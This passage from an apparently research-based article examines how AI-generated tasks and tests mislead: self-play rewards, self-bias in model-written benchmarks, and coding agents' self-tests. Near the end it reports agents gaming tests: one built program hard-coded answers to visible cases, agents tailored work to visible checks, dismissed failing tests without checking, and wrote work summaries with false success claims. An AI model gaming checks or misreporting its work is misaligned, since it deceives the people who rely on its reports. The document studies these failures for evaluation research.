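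chance of a wasted group = p^G + (1 − p)^G

The chance that the solver passes all eight attempts is less than 1% for a task it passes half the time, but 66% for a task it passes 95% of the time.

A natural reward for the proposer is therefore p(1 − p) itself. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses the more general form p^a(1 − p)^b and shows that the proposer does best by aiming for a success rate of about a/(a + b), which is one half when a and b are both 1. Liu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues instead use a tent-shaped reward, 1 − |2p − 1|. *More* (2026) uses 1 − p but gives nothing for a task that the solver never solves, so the reward is highest when the solver's success rate is just above zero.

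| Successes in 8 attempts | 4p(1 − p) | 1 − \|2p − 1\| | 1 − p, or 0 if never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact shape of the reward may not matter much. When *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) switched an existing system to the tent-shaped reward, final accuracy fell by 2%, although another system had used the same reward successfully.

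Training of this kind can work well. Liu and colleagues started with a 30-billion-parameter model that completed 25% of AppWorld's own test tasks. After self-play on tasks it wrote itself, it completed 60%. Training on human-written tasks instead brought it to 63%, and self-play followed by training on human-written tasks brought it to 69%. Having the proposer act in the apps before settling on a task was important. When it wrote tasks from a description alone, and the solver's most common end state served as the answer key, the trained model completed only 29%.

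### What a filtered success rate measures

Self-play systems usually also filter the tasks before training the solver on them. Jiang and colleagues remove every problem that the solver got right in all or none of its eight attempts. The solver has nothing left to learn from a problem it solves every time, and a problem it never solves may be impossible.

This is sensible for training, but it makes the success rate on the remaining tasks almost meaningless as a measure of ability. For example, two agents might attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent A always solves 60, solves 20 half the time and never solves the other 20, a success rate of 70%. Agent B always solves 10, solves 20 half the time and never solves the other 70, a success rate of 20%. If the developers filter the tasks separately for each agent, both are left with about 20 tasks and a success rate of 50%, because the filter has removed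 all the tasks that showed A to be the better agent.

The success rate also fails to show improvement. As an agent learns, it begins to reliably solve tasks it used to solve half the time, and the proposer replaces them with tasks the agent used to fail. If the proposer always hits its target of a one-half success rate, the rate will stay there however capable the solver becomes.

The attempts that the developers used for filtering also understate how often the agent succeeds on the tasks they kept. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on a task will still fail at least once in eight attempts 34% of the time, and the developers then keep the task. Because those eight attempts must include a failure, the average success rate across them is only 85%. Fresh attempts at such tasks would bring it back to 95%.

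### Where self-play still goes wrong

A proposer can meet its difficulty target with tasks that vary very little. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes two forms of a "diversity illusion". In one, tasks are worded differently but exercise the same skills. In the other, the system compares tasks only within one batch, so later batches can repeat earlier kinds of task. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) likewise found that the functional variety of a proposer's questions stopped growing early, and that the usual comparisons of wording did not detect this.

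That finding is a reason for caution about the diversity scores that Jiang and colleagues report. Their sample of 300 self-generated problems had a Vendi score of 244, compared with 178 for 300 problems from an existing training set. But they calculated these scores from single words and word pairs, so a problem about nurses' shifts and one about cargo ships would count as very different even if their equations were identical. As a separate safeguard, they limit how many stored problems may have the same type and the same numbers of variables and constraints.

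Progress can also level off quickly. Yu and colleagues describe two mathematics models that trained repeatedly on answers they had labelled themselves. In three rounds the smaller model's average score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds barely improved the scores or lowered them, which Yu and colleagues attribute to accumulated labelling errors. They also warn that proposers drift towards material the solver has already mastered, and that stored tasks become too easy as the solver improves. A rising success rate on self-generated tasks can therefore be a sign that training has stalled.

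A task can also look hard because it is badly posed. An impossible task gets the proposer no reward, since the solver never succeeds. But suppose the task is to refund the customer's latest order, the database holds two orders from the same minute, and only one of them, chosen arbitrarily, is marked correct in the answer key. The solver will guess right about half the time, and the proposer will receive the maximum reward. Huang and colleagues report that rewarding medium difficulty often leads to ill-posed or unsolvable tasks, so they give that reward only for tasks that pass a validity check.

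Such checks are essential. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested seven combinations of rewards and checks on predicting the output of functions written in Python and in a small artificial language. Without the check that runs each proposed program, training collapsed irreversibly whatever the rewards were. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on self-improving systems, likewise finds that demonstrated improvement is strongest where formal verifiers check the results and weakest where a model assesses itself.

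Even a varied set of valid, moderately hard tasks may teach the wrong things, because you can't tell from a success rate which skill a task exercises. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore uses 32 outside mathematics problems as a reference. It calculates how the solver's parameters would have to change to make the correct solution more likely, both for each proposed task and for the outside problems. The proposer gets a higher reward when the two changes point in more similar directions. The proposer never sees the outside problems, and the solver still practises only on self-generated programming tasks.

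This raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on programming and 2.7 on mathematics compared with rewarding the proposer for difficulty alone. Rewarding difficulty alone led to higher accuracy than giving no reward on programming (56.9% against 55.0%), but not on mathematics (47.7% against 48.0%), though the version without a reward was run only once.

A proposer that can see its reference problem may copy it. In a second experiment, on proving theorems, the proposer could see its reference theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of its eligible proposals were near-copies of that theorem, many with only the names changed. A penalty for similarity suppressed the copying. With that penalty, the solver proved as many of the target theorems as it did under the difficulty reward and used 40% fewer GPU-hours, though each method was run only once.

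### Training and measurement

Training can tolerate a skewed set of tasks. If the returns agent never practises on expired gift cards, it misses a chance to learn, but what it learns from other returns is still useful. Self-generated tasks are worth using for training if something outside the model, such as a program that runs the code or the saved state of an environment, determines whether an attempt succeeded. The developers also need other people's tasks to find out whether the training worked. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that the task-writer, solver and judge can adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines. Liu and colleagues could rule this out because they measured success on AppWorld's own test tasks.

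In measurement, by contrast, leaving out a kind of task biases the result, however long the test is. Some comparisons are still reliable despite this bias. Edy and colleagues ranked nine models on 81 of their self-generated AppWorld tasks and compared that ranking with the one from AppWorld's official test. The two rankings agreed on 34 of the 36 pairs of models, although the success rates differed because the self-generated tasks had been tuned to the abilities of GPT-5.4-mini. The agreement between rankings is encouraging for a team with a new environment and no test set, but it is one result in one environment, and the system had surveyed the apps and spread its tasks across them. A ranking based on unguided tasks like those Qwen3-4B chose would be less trustworthy.

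The developers of the returns agent could use self-generated tasks to compare two versions of it. They would have to fix one set in advance and give it to both versions, because a set tuned to each version would hide the difference between them. If the newer version solved more of the tasks, that would be some evidence of progress on the kinds of return in the set. To estimate how many customers will get the wrong refund, they would still need tasks that reflect what customers ask for.

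## How much do scores rise when a model writes its own test?

A self-written test can inflate a model's score in two ways. It can be easier than real work for every model, or it can favor the model that wrote it. Both problems matter to developers who want to predict failures in use, while the second is the main concern for those who only want to choose between models. Most measurements come from question answering and translation, with models current in 2024 or 2025, and only a few come from agents.

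### The author's advantage

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, isolate the author's advantage by comparing models with one another. They divide a model's score by the average score of a set of reference models on the same test:

relative score = model's score / average score of the reference models

Self-bias is then the difference between two relative scores:

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written test

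Suppose a model scores 66% on a human-written test where the reference models average 60%, and 84% on its own test, where they average 70%. Its relative scores are 1.1 and 1.2, so its self-bias is 0.1. If its relative score had stayed at 1.1, it would have scored 77% on its own test. So of the 18-point rise in its raw score, 11 points come from the test being easier and 7 from the model's advantage on a test it wrote.

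Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write tests in mathematics and language understanding and take one another's tests. They used two human-written tests, MATH and MMLU-Pro, for comparison. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 60%, a typical model would gain about 6 points on its own mathematics test and 3.5 on its own language understanding test.

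These averages are somewhat distorted. Some of the models had seen the human-written questions in training, which raised their relative scores on those tests and made their self-bias look smaller than it was, while models that hadn't seen the questions looked more biased than they were. The seven models also served as the reference models, so each model's advantage on its own test slightly raised the average that its score was divided by.

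A more important limitation is that the formula does not measure how much easier a test is for all models. If every competing agent had the same strengths and weaknesses as the returns agent, the returns agent's relative score would be 1 both on its own test and in use. Its self-bias would then be zero, even though its own test overstates its success rate by about six percentage points.

### Mostly a matter of wrong answer keys

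Yuan and colleagues separately measured how much three parts of a self-written test contribute to the advantage. For wording, they had the model rephrase the human-written questions and kept the human answers. For the choice of questions, they kept the model's own questions but had OpenAI's o3-mini, as a stand-in for human annotators, rephrase and answer them. For the answer key, they kept the human-written questions and used the model's answers as the key.

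| What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key only | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions only | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording only | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| The whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The separate effects of the three ingredients add up to more than their combined effect, so the effects overlap. The answer key makes up 67% of the sum of the separate effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

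A faulty answer key can create a large score gap between equally good models. As an extreme case, suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. One writes the key and later repeats all its answers, so it scores 100%. The other matches the key on the 64% of questions that both answer correctly, plus an occasional shared mistake, so it appears nearly 36 points worse. The actual effect is smaller because real models don't repeat every mistake, and they share some mistakes with each other.

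Models could still be choosing easy questions despite the small figure for question choice, because a relative score doesn't reveal when questions are easy for everyone. The models also had less freedom than the agent that kept choosing calculators and converters as its tasks, because they received a description of each subject and listed topics before writing.

### Mixing several authors

To remedy this, Yuan and colleagues propose having several models write the test together. Each model lists possible topics, reads the other models' lists, merges them into a better one and writes questions from it. A randomly chosen model then rephrases each question. All the models answer it, and the model that originally wrote it compares their answers and reasoning with its own answer key, which it can correct.

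Finally, they pool the questions, giving some authors a larger share than others. They start with equal shares and score every model on the pooled test. Authors whose own tests rank the models much as the pooled test does get a larger share, and the calculation repeats until the shares settle. A strongly biased test should disagree with the rest, so its author should get a smaller share. This avoids the need for a human-written test, which developers often don't have.

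Across mathematics, language understanding and commonsense reasoning, and two methods of writing questions, the full procedure cut the average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The results for mathematics, with the better of the two writing methods, show which steps mattered:

| Procedure | Self-bias | Correlation with human-written test |
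|---|---|---|
| One author | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| One author, with shared topics, rephrasing and corrected keys | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| The same, pooled in equal shares | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| The same, pooled in adjusted shares | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Most of the improvement comes from pooling the questions, which is also the easiest step to carry out. Adding more authors helps too. With adjusted shares, self-bias fell from 0.030 with three authors to 0.005 with seven. More questions don't help much. When Yuan and colleagues raised the number of questions per topic area from 50 to 200, the self-bias of the equal mixture stayed at 0.021. The full procedure uses about 30% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

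A high correlation only means that models with higher scores on one test tend to have higher scores on the other. If a generated test added 20 points to every model's score, the correlation would still be perfect. Pooling therefore helps developers choose between models, but they can't use the pooled score to work out how often a model will fail in use.

### Three models that each rank themselves first

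When there is no answer key, a model may also have to judge the results. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied this for translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for every language pair. All three translated the texts, and the model that wrote them judged the translations. The table gives each translator's average rank for translations into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Lower is better, and ties keep the averages below 2.

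| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model comes first on its own test, so a developer who used only one of these tests would choose whichever model had written it. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests. For Claude this is 1.12 − 1.67, or −0.55, and for Gemini and GPT-4.1 it is −0.26 and −0.29. The other two tests also favour the models that wrote them, which pushes Claude down, so part of its 0.55 gap comes from their bias.

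Xu and colleagues separated the effect of writing a test from the effect of judging it by having an independent translation-scoring program judge the same kind of test. The self-bias shrank to −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude. Most of GPT-4.1's advantage therefore came from the texts it wrote, while most of Claude's came from its judgements.

The texts favour their author partly because of what Xu and colleagues call translatability bias. In the main experiment, each model wrote a text together with a reference translation, which could steer it away from anything it couldn't translate. Something similar happens when developers keep only the tasks that an agent has completed. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts without translations, the translation error score was 8.5, and it fell to 2.7 when Gemini wrote both together. For GPT-4.1 and Claude, the error scores fell by less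 than one point. Gemini also produced much garbled, repetitive text when it wrote without translations, so part of its improvement may come from cleaner text.

Dropping the reference translations didn't remove the self-bias, and neither did the instructions, which already asked for varied topics, lengths, styles and complexity. A model asked for variety can change the topic but can't use words and constructions it doesn't know. In Bemba and Aymara, each model reused a small stock of phrases, so its texts on different topics resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. At least ten repeated four-word sequences appeared in 22% of Gemini's texts, 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. The models translated their own garbled texts better than their competitors did.

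Choosing varied texts after generation worked better than asking for them. From each set of 200, Xu and colleagues selected the 50 texts that least resembled the rest and the 50 that most resembled them. With the independent program as judge, self-bias was −0.17 on Gemini's most varied texts and −0.24 on its most repetitive ones. The figures were −0.20 and −0.30 for GPT-4.1, and +0.05 and −0.21 for Claude.

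Self-bias was much weaker when the models wrote English text to be translated into Bemba or Aymara. In a separate experiment with open-ended chatbot questions, Gemini and Claude had near-zero bias in English and Korean, but GPT-4.1's was about −0.2 in both languages, much the same as in Bemba. Xu and colleagues nonetheless describe the bias in English and Korean as near zero. The models' tests were still useful for comparing much weaker models, because the tests from all three models ranked the same three open models in the same order.

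Other studies show how hard it is to tell whether a judge that scores its own family's answers higher is biased or correct. In *League of LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's models gave their own family's answers an average of 79.9 points and other answers 70.9, but their family's answers may have been better. DeepSeek's models showed a gap of less than one point. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same eight answers to medical questions. Judges placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that a judge that is unsure about a hard question may pick its own wrong answer by chance, and that reported bias drops substantially once researchers allow for this.

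### Tests that are easier for everyone

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, measured how easy model-written tests are, which relative scores don't show. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests, DROP, which requires reasoning about quantities, and CondaQA, which is about negation. After they had improved the instructions many times, 89% of the generated questions for DROP and 73% of those for CondaQA met the original guidelines. They used only the questions that met the guidelines, took the answers from people, and dropped questions on which fewer than two of three people agreed.

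| Model | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 |

DROP scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, and CondaQA scores are percentages of correct answers. On DROP, every model gained between 17 and 24 points. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the test, gained 22.5, about as much as two other models. With these five models as the reference set, the formula from *SILENCER* gives GPT-4 Turbo a self-bias of 0.03 on DROP and −0.05 on CondaQA. A model's raw score can therefore rise a lot with almost no self-bias, especially when people supply the answer key.

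The generated version of DROP preserved the order of the five models, but the generated version of CondaQA moved GPT-4o from last place to first. On a stricter measure, which requires correct answers to the same question about four versions of a passage, Llama fell from first to last. Judging by the percentages, this measure covered only 43 human-written sets and 44 generated ones, of which Llama got 22 and 16 right. This is enough to distrust the generated ranking, but the samples are too small to conclude much about Llama.

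Part of the gap on DROP may exist because people made the original test deliberately hard. They had to write questions that an early reading program failed to answer, while GPT-4 Turbo only had to follow the guidelines.

Expert review didn't reveal the difference in difficulty. Gill and colleagues showed 16 language-technology researchers pairs of human-written and generated items and asked which better met the guidelines. The researchers often preferred the generated items, probably because they were simpler and followed the guidelines more literally. A developer who checks model-written tasks only for correctness could therefore approve a test that is far too easy.

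### Tests written from documents

A model that takes answers from a document can write questions it couldn't answer on its own. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, split documents into sections and have a model list the topics in each section. For every topic, the model writes a question, an answer and an explanation of the answer. The models that take the test see only the question.

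Majurski and Matuszek compared model-written tests with human-written ones, using passages and questions from twelve existing collections. With multiple-choice questions pooled from five models, the rank correlation between the generated and human-written tests was 0.91, and the correlation of the scores was 0.74. With open-ended questions, the rank correlation fell to 0.61. Llama 4 Maverick had reworded most of the human-written questions and invented wrong options where these were missing. It also generated the multiple-choice tests that agreed best with the human-written ones, but rewording by two other models made little difference to the results.

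They also recreated six subjects of MMLU-Pro from textbooks, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to write the questions. Scores on the recreated test had a correlation of 0.78 with scores on the original, although the questions covered different topics. When they checked 120 of the generated questions by hand, 111 had a correct question and answer, so about 7.5% of the test was faulty even though the model had access to the textbook.

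The results depended heavily on which model wrote the test. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote it, nearly every model scored close to 100%, and the correlation with scores on the human-written questions was only 0.28. Its questions were very long, and Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the extra detail gave the answers away. A developer who tested only one model this way would see an almost perfect score and might credit the model. Giving the same test to a much weaker model would expose the problem. Majurski and Matuszek don't yet consider their method suitable for the most capable models.

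Writing questions from documents doesn't always remove the author's advantage either. For *OenoBench*, Khudov (2026) had five models turn facts about wine from official registers, journals and reference works into multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's models scored 9 to 10 points higher on questions that Claude had written than on the rest. OpenAI's models showed no difference, and Google's scored 6 to 10 points lower on questions by Gemini. Gemini's questions were harder for every model, so the lower scores don't mean that Gemini is biased against itself. Claude's questions were easier only for Anthropic's models. Khudov attributes this to leftover traces of Claude's style, but didn't test that explanation.

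### Agents and newer models

For agents, the difficulty of a test also depends heavily on which model wrote it. In *EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026), eight models each wrote six cybersecurity tasks and attempted all 48. On tasks by GPT-5.6 Terra, the other models averaged 3.2 points out of 10. The corresponding averages were 4.0 for tasks by GPT-5.6 Luna, 4.2 for those by GPT-5.5, and at least 6.4 for those by each of the remaining five models. These differences remained after Guo and colleagues had removed every task that an older DeepSeek model solved completely. If each model had taken only its own test, the scores would have been impossible to compare.

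Today's agents also can't reliably set the difficulty of tasks for a particular model. *AutoDataBench* (2026) gave five agents records of how DeepSeek-V4-Pro behaved. They could tailor tasks to that model, but couldn't write tasks that it would solve only some of the time.

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of self-bias in agents. Models from several families proposed goals for agents that use online services such as databases and file stores. An agent pursued each goal, and a model turned each successful run into a list of effects that any solution must produce. A program, not a model, then checked whether the tested agents had produced those effects. Although an agent had completed every task once, the best models solved only about half the tasks under pass^3 (success in all three attempts), and 31% were solved by none of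 the 24 models.

For 17 of the models, a member of the same family had written some of the tasks. On average they scored only 0.5 points higher on their own family's tasks than on the rest, but the individual differences were large:

| Model | Own family's tasks | Other tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.2% | 24.0% | +28.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.9% | 46.4% | +25.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.2% | 39.3% | +8.9 |
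| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.7% | 46.3% | +0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 41.8% | −18.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 24.0% | 43.0% | −19.0 |

These are raw differences, so they mix self-bias with the difficulty of each family's tasks. GLM-5.1's 25.5-point difference would be self-bias only if other models found its family's tasks no easier than the rest. Judging from the overall scores, Claude Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax-M3 had only 25 to 30 tasks from their own families, so their figures are rough. An average near zero therefore doesn't rule out a large self-bias in some models.

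The scoring method could itself give relatives an advantage. To treat all models alike, Kamiński and colleagues replay the services' recorded responses instead of contacting the services again. An agent that makes a request unlike any in the recording gets an error, even if the request would have worked on the live service. An agent that tends to take the same route as the one that made the recording is less likely to get such errors.

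Kamiński and colleagues recalculated every model's score without the tasks written by its own model family. GLM-5.1 fell from 50.3% to 46.4% and from second place to third, and the rest of the ranking hardly changed. Evaluators can make the same correction if they pool tasks from several authors and record who wrote each one.

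## Does passing its own checks show that an agent's work is right?

Coding agents also typically write tests for their own code during a task, run them, and stop once they pass. Someone who didn't follow the work may take the final pass as evidence that the code is right. This evidence is weaker the more often the agent's tests also pass when the code is wrong.

### When the agent's own tests pass

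In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten coding agents 73 tasks from the histories of 53 open-source projects. Each task follows one software feature as its developers extended it, in 2 to 10 stages, with 263 stages in all. In one task, the agent first writes a function that starts a job, then a function that starts a job and waits for it to finish, and then support for jobs that use files. For every stage, the agent gets a description of the required behaviour, a list of acceptance criteria, and the exact names that other code will use to call the new functions. It can run any tests it likes. When it finishes, hidden tests check the new behaviour and the old. The agent never learns the results, and it builds the next stage on its existing code, even if that code failed the tests.

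The agent's own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that the agents' tests passed on about 77% of the stages they got right and about 70% of those they got wrong. If the tests had instead passed on 95% of the right stages and 20% of the wrong ones, a pass would have raised the chance that a stage was right from 50% to about 83%.

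Claude Opus 5.5 was the strongest of the ten agents, but its own test results were no more informative. It passed the hidden tests for new behaviour in 68.6% of the stages where its own tests passed and 68.1% of the stages where they failed.

The result of the previous stage was a far better guide than the agent's tests:

| Stages | Share that passed the hidden tests | Share among those where the agent's own tests passed |
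|---|---|---|
| All | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| After a successful stage | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| After a failed stage | 22.6% | 24.5% |

After a failed stage, the agent builds on faulty code, and its new tests rarely cover the earlier requirements. It did not detect the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. It repaired the error in 34 of the 50 stages where it did detect it, so finding the error seems to be harder than repairing it.

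A pass may mean so little partly because agents normally keep working until their tests pass, so a final pass is likely whether or not the code is right. Developers have the same problem if they repeat a 200-task test until the agent gets a perfect score.

The agents also made little use of failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with one, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before it. The agent could easily check this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but the agents did so in only 23 of the 321 cases. They weren't always wrong to ignore the failure, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test still passed the hidden tests.

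Unnoticed errors matter more as a feature grows. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 83.6% of first stages but completed only 49.3% of whole features, and for all ten agents together the figures were 62.7% and 28.5%. Claude didn't have to get worse along the way for this to happen. If every earlier stage had succeeded, it passed the next one 79.2% of the time. For a feature with three stages, that gives

0.836 × 0.792 × 0.792 = 52%

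A developer who tests only the latest addition will miss some of these failures. Of 273 attempts that passed the hidden tests for the last stage, 69 failed the tests for the complete feature. All these figures describe unattended work. In practice, users often point out a failure before they ask for the next extension, but Wang, Wu and colleagues deliberately left out such feedback.

### Covering a requirement with the wrong expectation

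Checks that cover every requirement are a good sign, but they don't guarantee that the work is right. The agents' checks covered all the acceptance criteria in 68.4% of stages. Of those stages, 54.9% passed the hidden tests for new behaviour, compared with 42.1% of stages where the checks covered only some criteria. The gap was about as large when Wang, Wu and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task.

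They failed partly because a test consists of a situation and an expected result, and the agent can get the expected result wrong. Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to write code that accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, and the agent counts the days from the order instead. It writes a test in which a customer orders a shirt on 1 March, receives it on 10 March and returns it on 5 April. The agent sets the expected result to a refusal, because 35 days have passed since the order. The code refuses the return, so the test passes. The test covers the right requirement, but the shirt arrived only 26 days before the return, so the shop owes the customer a refund. The agent has put the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test, just as a model can put one into a task, its answer key and its solution.

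Wang, Wu and colleagues found 239 stages in which the agent's work failed the hidden tests even though the checks covered every criterion and the agent's own tests passed. They counted only stages where no failure in the previous stage could explain the result. In 54.4% of them the agent had misread the description or written faulty logic, and in 24.3% it had missed a case or left part of the work undone.

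To check whether the hidden tests were fair, the first author examined 60 such stages and, for each one, traced the source of the first expectation that the agent's code failed to meet. A specification stated the expectation outright in 34 stages. The expectation followed from the specifications in another 12 and from the agent's starting code in the remaining 14. The agents therefore had a basis for the right answer in all 60 stages, though one person made all these judgements.

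An agent's own tests can easily overlook a missing or misnamed function, because they call each function by whatever name the agent gave it. In 228 stages, the hidden tests couldn't compile because of something the agent had done, most often because a function was missing or had the wrong form. About three quarters of the missing names appeared in a specification the agent had received.

### High scores on visible cases

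Checks written by somebody else don't repeat the agent's misreadings of the task, but an agent that can see them may fit its work to them. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) looked for this by having coding agents build other agents. In ten of its 25 tasks, the coding agent starts with an empty folder, a written requirement and two example cases. One requirement is for an agent that translates scientific papers and shows the original next to the translation. The coding agent can submit up to ten versions over eight hours, and after each one it gets scores and comments for the two example cases.

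The researchers then freeze the product and run it on six held-out cases. A language model scores the results out of 100, using criteria based on the requirement. A product that crashes, runs out of time or produces no readable output gets zero.

Five models each attempted all ten tasks. In 11 of the 50 runs, the last score on the visible cases was at least 90. The agents built in those runs averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases.

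The crudest example came from Qwen3.6, which had to build an agent that analyses databases. Its program searched each request for phrases from the two visible cases and ran prewritten queries for whichever case it recognised, without ever calling the language model that was supposed to do the analysis. The program's score on the visible cases rose from 38 to 99 over ten rounds and ended at 96, although the last comments already criticised it for switching between fixed displays. On five of the held-out cases, it stopped within a hundredth of a second because it recognised neither type of request, and on the sixth it looked for a table that didn't exist.

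Only one of the 11 products relied on hard-coding like this. More often, products didn't work at all on new inputs. Across the nine tasks with usable records, 58% of the held-out runs scored zero because the product crashed, timed out or otherwise broke a basic condition. A language model that reviewed the code without running it couldn't tell which products would fail. It gave an average of 44.2 points to products that later scored zero and 45.8 to the others, excluding those by Qwen3.6, which did worst on both measures.

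Some of the gap is by design, because the held-out cases test requirements that the two visible cases leave out. Five other tasks avoid this by drawing the visible and held-out cases from the same pool. In these tasks, the coding agent improves an existing agent on a public benchmark. The improved versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and only 1.8 on the held-out ones. In 14 of the 25 runs, the coding agent had tailored its changes to the visible cases. Luck also contributed. The researchers kept the version with the best visible score, and in 19 runs that version beat the next best by at most one solved case, so a lucky score could easily decide the choice.

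GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the five tested models, drafted the test's requirements, visible and held-out cases, and marking criteria, which the researchers then revised. It also judged the results of the ten tasks that start from nothing. It came third on those tasks, with an average of 13.7, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first with 19.1. The experiment can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored lower on somebody else's cases. But GPT-5.6 Sol drafted both the visible and the held-out cases, so its authorship doesn't easily explain the gap between results on the two.

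Repairs to scientific software can also pass the tests an agent sees and fail hidden ones. In *SWE-bench Science*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) let agents run a set of public tests but kept a second set private. The private tests check whether a repair works beyond the visible example by changing, for instance, the scale of the data, the order of the inputs or the boundary conditions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed every public test on all 119 tasks, but it passed 73% of the private tests on average, and all of them on only 42% of tasks. Claude Opus 5, which fully solved more tasks than any other model, scored 96.6% on the public tests but passed all the private ones on only 47.9% of tasks.

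### Requirements that the tests leave out

Even tests that the agent never sees can omit things that users care about. METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, compared automatic scoring with human review in its 2025 *Research Update*. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the project developers' tests for these tasks 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions and judged that none was ready to be added to the project.

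Only four of those 15 solutions had passed the developers' tests, so the comparison is based on a small sample. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. The agent's work was unfinished but useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one of the four, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours on average for a whole task.

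METR (2026) later repeated the comparison with better methods. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes by five models. Most of the changes had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests.

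The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, some for breaking unrelated code, and some for not solving the problem. METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, because they had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human developer normally would. The study also included no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. OpenAI has pointed out that tests can be too strict as well, because developers often write them for one particular solution. But when the maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they found an acceptable one for only one of 27 tasks.

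In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had been told about such extra requirements, so not knowing about them couldn't explain a rejection. They collected demands that reviewers had made of real code changes and built 303 repair tasks around them. In one task, a program silently accepts a type of data that it can't export, and the agent has to make it report an error. The reviewer also wants the error message to name the unsupported type. One hidden test checks whether the program reports an error, and another checks whether the message names the type.

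Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the first kind of test, but 221 of these (34%) failed the second. The failure rate was 29.5% for GPT-5.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4o-mini, a much older and weaker model. The agents did worst on requirements beyond the immediate fault, such as fixing the same problem in related situations or releasing resources after use.

Stating the demand did help. Without it, 45% of GPT-5.5's working repairs broke the demand. Across the four models, stating it raised the number of repairs that passed both tests from 360 to 423. But the share of repairs that passed the first test fell by 0.7 to 9.9 percentage points, depending on the model, perhaps because the extra demand made the job harder.

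He and colleagues kept a task only if they could show that a natural repair might fix the fault and still violate the reviewer's demand, so the 34% isn't an estimate for everyday repairs. Agents will do better where the natural repair also meets the demand.

### False reports of success

Most users don't have hidden tests and read the agent's own summary instead. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 of these summaries from real working sessions with the records of what the agent had done. In 37% of them, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported, so the figure includes unsupported claims that may have been true.

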